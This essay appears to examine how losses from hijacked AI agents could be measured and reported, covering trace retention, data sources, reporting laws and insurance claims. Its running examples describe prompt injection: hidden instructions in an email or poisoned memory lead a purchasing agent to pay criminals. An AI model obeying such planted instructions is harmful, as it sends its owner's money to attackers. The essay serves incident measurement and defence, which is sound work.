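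Storing traces as text is cheap. If the average trace is 200 kilobytes, a year's 400 million tasks would fill 80 terabytes, which would cost $1,600 a month to store at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Agents that work through a browser may also save screenshots. If these brought the average trace to ten megabytes, storage would cost $80,000 a month, though few companies would need to keep every image.

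Privacy is a more serious obstacle. The property company's trace contains every email its agent read between 3 and 20 March, including messages from tenants who may not know the agent exists. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting a redacted trace in the incident report and keeping the full one for investigators who request it. But redacting the attacker's account number would remove the easiest way to link this theft to others. Replacing each account number with a code that stays the same in every report would preserve the link.

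Companies also have to decide how long to keep traces. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Thirty days would have been enough for the property company, which discovered the theft after 17 days, but not for an attack through poisoned memory that caused a loss months later. Some customers have agreements under which the AI provider stores nothing, so only the customer could keep the trace. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. For other agents, a company could delete the text after a few months and keep only the time, tool, amount and a code for the recipient of each action, which would show where money went but not why the agent sent it.

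Collecting everyone's full traces in one place would create an attractive target for thieves. It would be safer to leave the traces with their owners, let approved reviewers search them there, and publish only the counts.

Filling in the record also takes time. If each record took 40 hours at $60 an hour, documenting 500 incidents would cost $1.2 million, or 3% of the $40 million in losses. A cheaper plan would require the full record for every loss above $100,000 and for a random one in 20 of the rest, with a one-hour version for the others. If 40 incidents exceeded $100,000, this plan would produce 63 full records and 437 short ones for about $177,000. The selection needs to be random because companies would probably choose to document the cases they understood best. An estimator could then count each of the 23 smaller incidents with a full record as 20 incidents.

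## Who could supply the data, and why they often do not

The property company's incident record combined facts from the company, its bank, its insurer and the unpaid roofer. In most thefts these facts stay with separate organisations, and each has reasons to keep its part private or present it selectively.

| Source | What it shows | What is missing | Reasons to withhold or inflate |
|---|---|---|---|
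| Firms that use agents | Money lost, staff time, outside help | Compromises nobody noticed, most losses to other people | Fear of lawsuits and embarrassment, or a wish for a larger insurance payout |
| AI developers and agent platforms | Traces, and similar attacks on many customers | What happened to the money, and agents that run on other companies' servers | Reputation and possible liability, or a security product to sell |
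| Banks and payment networks | Amounts, recipients, refunds | What the customer told the agent to do | Pressure to refund customers, or a wish to advertise prevented losses |
| Insurers | Losses they have investigated | Uninsured and excluded losses | Competitors could use the data to set prices |
| Police | Complaints, and sometimes a criminal's seized accounts | Crimes nobody reported, and often the agent's part in them | Active investigations, or a case for a bigger budget |
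| Public blockchains | The time and amount of every transfer | Who owns an address, and whether a person or an agent approved the payment | None, but the firms that interpret the data sell tracing services |

AI developers are well placed to find compromises, but not to estimate the resulting losses. Suppose a developer finds the same planted instruction to pay a particular account in 300 customers' traces. The developer can't tell how many payments went through. The bank that holds the account can see 40 incoming payments of $5,000 each, but can't tell whether agents made any of them. If the two could match their records, they might find that agents sent 25 of the payments, for a loss of $125,000, and that the criminal had tricked people into sending the other 15.

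The developer has a good reason not to volunteer its half of the data, because a trace of an agent obeying a thief could become evidence against the company. The law on the developer's liability is still unsettled, and Surnow notes that court cases against OpenAI are under way. The agent's owner is in a worse position, since US courts usually hold the attacked company responsible.

Payment networks such as Visa also have much of the exposure data an estimator needs, but they can count only the agents they recognise. An agent that types in its owner's card details may look like an ordinary shopper.

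### Would anyone have to report a $200,000 theft?

Suppose a privately owned pump manufacturer with 400 staff and factories in the United States and Europe uses an agent to buy parts. Hidden instructions in an email hijack the agent, which sends $200,000 to a criminal. The factories keep running. The table shows how five reporting laws would treat the theft.

| Law | Position in late 2026 | Is a report required? | Would it state the loss? |
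|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US critical infrastructure) | Final rule awaiting White House approval | No, and probably not under the proposed rule either | The proposal asks for a description of the economic impact, not a sum |
| SEC disclosure rule (US listed companies) | In force | No, because the company is private | Listed companies describe the impact but need not always give a sum |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No, and probably not after those dates | No report |
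| DORA (EU financial firms) | In force | Not by the manufacturer | Yes, for major incidents at financial firms |
| SB 53 (California, advanced AI models) | In force | No | No |

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closest to covering the theft. It will require companies to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and the White House was still reviewing it on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The draft final rule is not public, according to the law firm Wiley in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so companies can plan only from the version CISA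 proposed in 2024.

That version covers machinery makers of any size, including the pump manufacturer. It would require them to report "substantial" incidents, meaning those that seriously damage the security of their systems, threaten safety, or disrupt business. One fraudulent payment would probably not qualify. They would also have to report unauthorised access to their systems or private information through a compromised supplier, however little harm it does. The pump manufacturer might therefore have to report a break-in that came through a tampered tool and cost it almost nothing, but not the loss of $200,000 through an email.

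CISA's proposal is stricter about ransoms than thefts. If the manufacturer had paid $200,000 to unlock its computers, it would have to report the payment within 24 hours and state the amount. For other incidents, CISA would ask only for information "such as" the direct economic impact on operations, to the extent available. Companies would have to update their reports when they learned something substantially new, so they could add a sum later. They would also have to keep relevant logs for at least two years. The proposal doesn't mention agents' traces, but it would be hard to argue that a trace of the theft isn't a relevant log.

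The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to describe the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a material incident, as the online guide *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* explains. Even if the manufacturer were listed, a $200,000 loss would probably not be material. The SEC may also narrow or rescind the rule. According to LexBlog, trade associations want it rescinded because early disclosures are often incomplete and lead to class actions. They argue that companies would still disclose material incidents under other rules. If the SEC keeps the rule, they would accept a narrower definition of an incident. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), from a group of financial trade bodies, asks the SEC to make matching changes for foreign companies.

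In the EU, the AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU amended the law in July 2026. The official text on EUR-Lex postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement refers to the chapter on high-risk systems and doesn't mention the reporting duty, which is in a different chapter. Latvia's central bank states in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the duty starts on the same two dates. This reading makes sense because a provider can't report incidents involving high-risk systems until the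 law defines which systems those are.

Buying pump parts is not among the listed uses, so the theft would probably stay outside the AI Act even in 2028. If an agent did count as high-risk, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that serious harm to property would be enough to require a report. The law firm expected the draft template to show clearly whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, but it does not. Without such a field, someone compiling a database could easily count one incident three times.

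Under the July amendment, the EU's AI Office will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it will receive serious-incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help estimators because a single office could notice a flaw shared by many agents that separate national authorities might each see only once.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU, which must report major computer incidents on standard templates. For their AI systems, the AI Act requires a second report only if an incident affects fundamental rights, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. DORA's detailed rules count losses above €100,000 as one sign of a major incident, and the final report has fields for the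 gross loss and any money recovered, which are the figures an estimator needs. If the hijacked agent had belonged to a payment company, the company's DORA report might well have recorded the loss. The pump manufacturer's bank has nothing to report because its own systems worked normally.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models, not to the companies that use them. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. A theft of $200,000 would fall far below the property threshold. Developers must describe a reported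 incident briefly but do not have to state the amount lost.

So these laws could leave the theft out of every official register. The manufacturer could still report it to CISA voluntarily, and the agency can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure. On CISA's new form, released in November, companies indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, according to Mascellino. They could reasonably classify a planted instruction as social engineering or hacking, so two companies might report the same attack differently.

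### What insurers cover

Insurers have a stronger reason than most regulators to find out what a compromised agent cost, because they may have to pay for it. But as Trout and colleagues warned, most agent risk is now covered silently, under older policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it, so many insurers don't ask whether an agent was involved.

Some insurers are adding exclusions for AI, and others have begun to cover it explicitly, though Trout and colleagues call the new coverage early and inconsistent. They cite a survey in which more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for advanced AI. They think coverage worth billions of dollars for a single company is possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards.

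Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts, may be too confident about their clients. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues see a significant disconnect here, but it is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature" and Lloyd's clients may be better run than the average business. Many of those clients may also not use autonomous agents yet.

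Insurance policies that explicitly cover or exclude losses from hijacked agents would improve the data, because the insurer would have to establish whether a hijacking took place before paying or refusing a claim. Under a policy that doesn't mention them, the insurer can settle the pump manufacturer's claim as ordinary payment fraud. Exclusions could also hide some losses, however, because a company that knows its policy excludes the loss may never make a claim.

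Exclusions could also keep the largest events out of the data. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude risks they can't yet insure, such as losses from a failure at the company that supplies the AI model. That is sensible, but if a shared flaw like the one in the earlier example then caused $10 billion in losses, paid claims might include none of them.

### Why claims are reliable but incomplete

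Insurers check losses before paying for them, but they can pay far less than the client lost. For example, if a client's agent is compromised and its policy has a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the insurer pays nothing for a loss below $25,000 and at most $1 million for a larger one.

| Client's loss | Insurer pays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $0 | Below the deductible |
| $20,000 | $0 | Below the deductible |
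| $60,000 | $35,000 | Loss minus the deductible |
| $400,000 | $0 | The client lacked a safeguard that the policy required |
| $3 million | $1 million | Policy limit |
| **$3,488,000** | **$1,035,000** | |

Paid claims would show two of the five incidents and 30% of the money lost. The insurer's files would show $3.46 million, or 99% of the total, if the client with the $400,000 loss made a claim and the insurer recorded full losses as well as payments. Researchers should therefore ask for data on refused claims and full losses, not only payments.

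But those extra figures would be less reliable. An adjuster who knows that a loss exceeds the policy limit has little reason to check whether it was $3 million or $4 million, and one who has refused a claim has no reason to check the amount. The food company Mondelez claimed $100 million for damage from NotPetya. Clayton reported in 2019 that Mondelez's insurer, Zurich, had refused to pay, citing a clause on acts of war and arguing that a property policy didn't cover cyberattacks. At that point, counting only paid claims would have put the loss at zero, while counting all claims would have included $100 million that Zurich had not accepted.

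Claims from insured firms also can't simply be scaled up to a whole country. Insurers may refuse companies with weak security, which would make insured firms safer than average, but companies that expect losses are more eager to buy a policy. Nobody knows which effect is larger for agents.

### Confidential reports, pooled claims and research centres

Companies fear that a report will be used against them, and the usual remedy is legal protection. Under CISA's proposal, reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and a company would not give up legal privilege by filing one. Other agencies could not use information obtained solely through a report to punish the company, unless they had agreed to accept the CISA report in place of one filed with them, according to Cooley's *CISA opens notice and comment process on CIRCIA draft regulations*. Companies would have a reason to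 report early, because one that stayed silent until CISA issued a subpoena would lose these protections, and CISA could pass what it learned to prosecutors.

Trout and colleagues want the US standards agency NIST to run a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots can tell NASA about mistakes without fear, partly because NASA does not regulate them. Such a system is good at revealing new kinds of failure, but it would be a weaker basis for estimating total damage. Volunteers are not a random sample, and nobody can match an anonymous report to an insurer's record of the same theft. A coded incident number would allow matching without revealing the company's name.

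Insurers could pool their claims. Trout and colleagues propose a shared incident database like CyberAcuView, a joint venture of cyber insurers. They also point to the Closed Claims Project, which collected settled malpractice claims and turned them into advice for doctors. By their account, the advice helped to sharply reduce deaths, and insurance became easier to get. Insurers could also require a structured investigation report before settling a major claim, so that a company would have to document the incident properly to be paid.

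An insurer with a large claims history may not want to share it with smaller rivals. Trout and colleagues reply that agents change so fast that old claims soon lose their value, so a private collection gives only a short-lived advantage. This is a fair argument for sharing, but the same rapid change makes a shared database a poor guide to future losses.

A research centre can combine data from organisations that would not share it with each other. Clayton, who directed the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, had spent two decades obtaining data from companies under private confidentiality agreements. This was slow, and other researchers could not repeat his work or check his conclusions. The Centre instead collected data once and shared it with any academic group that signed a standard legal agreement. More than 25 groups had signed by 2019. Companies deal with one organisation that checks the researchers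 and handles the paperwork, and the data never becomes public.

For agents, such a centre could match an AI developer's traces to a bank's payments, as in the example of the 25 agents that each sent $5,000. It could also compare an insurer's list of incidents with a security company's and estimate how many were on neither. But it couldn't compel anyone to take part, and companies with the most embarrassing losses would have the least reason to. Its funding may also be temporary. In 2019 the Cambridge centre had a five-year public grant and some other funding.

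Pooled insurance claims are probably the best place to start, because insurers already collect and check the amounts. A research centre should hold the claims so that it can match them to bank records and outsiders can test the results. Only a legal duty to report losses could capture a large loss at an uninsured company that preferred to say nothing.

### Cost, lawsuits and exposed weaknesses

Companies object that reporting duties cost too much and produce too little. Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists complaints that CIRCIA would cover too many companies, flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, overlap with other rules and collect sensitive information from victims. CISA responded by planning public meetings on the proposal's "scope and burden", but a lapse in government funding delayed them until June, according to the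 Federal Register's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2026).

Where reporting rules overlap, the proposal would let a company report only to another agency if that agency asked for similar information and had an agreement to share it with CISA. How much duplicate reporting this would prevent depends on how many agencies sign such agreements. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements.

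A high reporting threshold would avoid most minor reports. In the illustrative estimate of 4,000 incidents a year, with a median loss of $20,000 and σ of 2.5, only about 6% of incidents cost more than $1 million, but they account for more than 80% of total losses. A duty to report losses above $1 million would produce about 235 reports a year. If each report took 40 hours at $60 an hour, they would cost $564,000 in total, compared with losses of about $1.8 billion. If σ were 2, the same threshold would capture only about half of the losses. Some companies would no doubt put their losses just below $1 million to avoid reporting them.

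The fear of lawsuits is harder to address. Confidentiality can keep a report from the public and most regulators, but customers who learn of a theft another way can still sue. The trade associations are also right that early figures are often wrong. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first estimated its losses from a malware outbreak at $255 million and later cut the figure to $84 million, as Clayton noted. Publishing the first estimate could have harmed the company needlessly.

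But someone estimating annual losses can wait six months for a final figure, while CISA wants reports within 72 hours so that it can warn other targets. A law could require a quick confidential notice without a loss amount, followed by a checked figure that the government publishes only as part of a total. If one company lost $6 billion in a theft, even the annual total could identify the company, but a theft that large is usually public already.

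Companies also worry that reports will reveal their weaknesses to attackers. A thief could use a description of what an agent may do without approval, or the text of an instruction that worked. Estimators don't need most of this. They need the amount lost, the date, the type of attack and a way to match records, while the developer needs the technical details to fix the flaw. Sending the two sets of information to different places would reduce the damage from a leak. If companies keep attacks secret, however, an attacker who has found an instruction that works can keep using it on other companies until one of them tells the developer.
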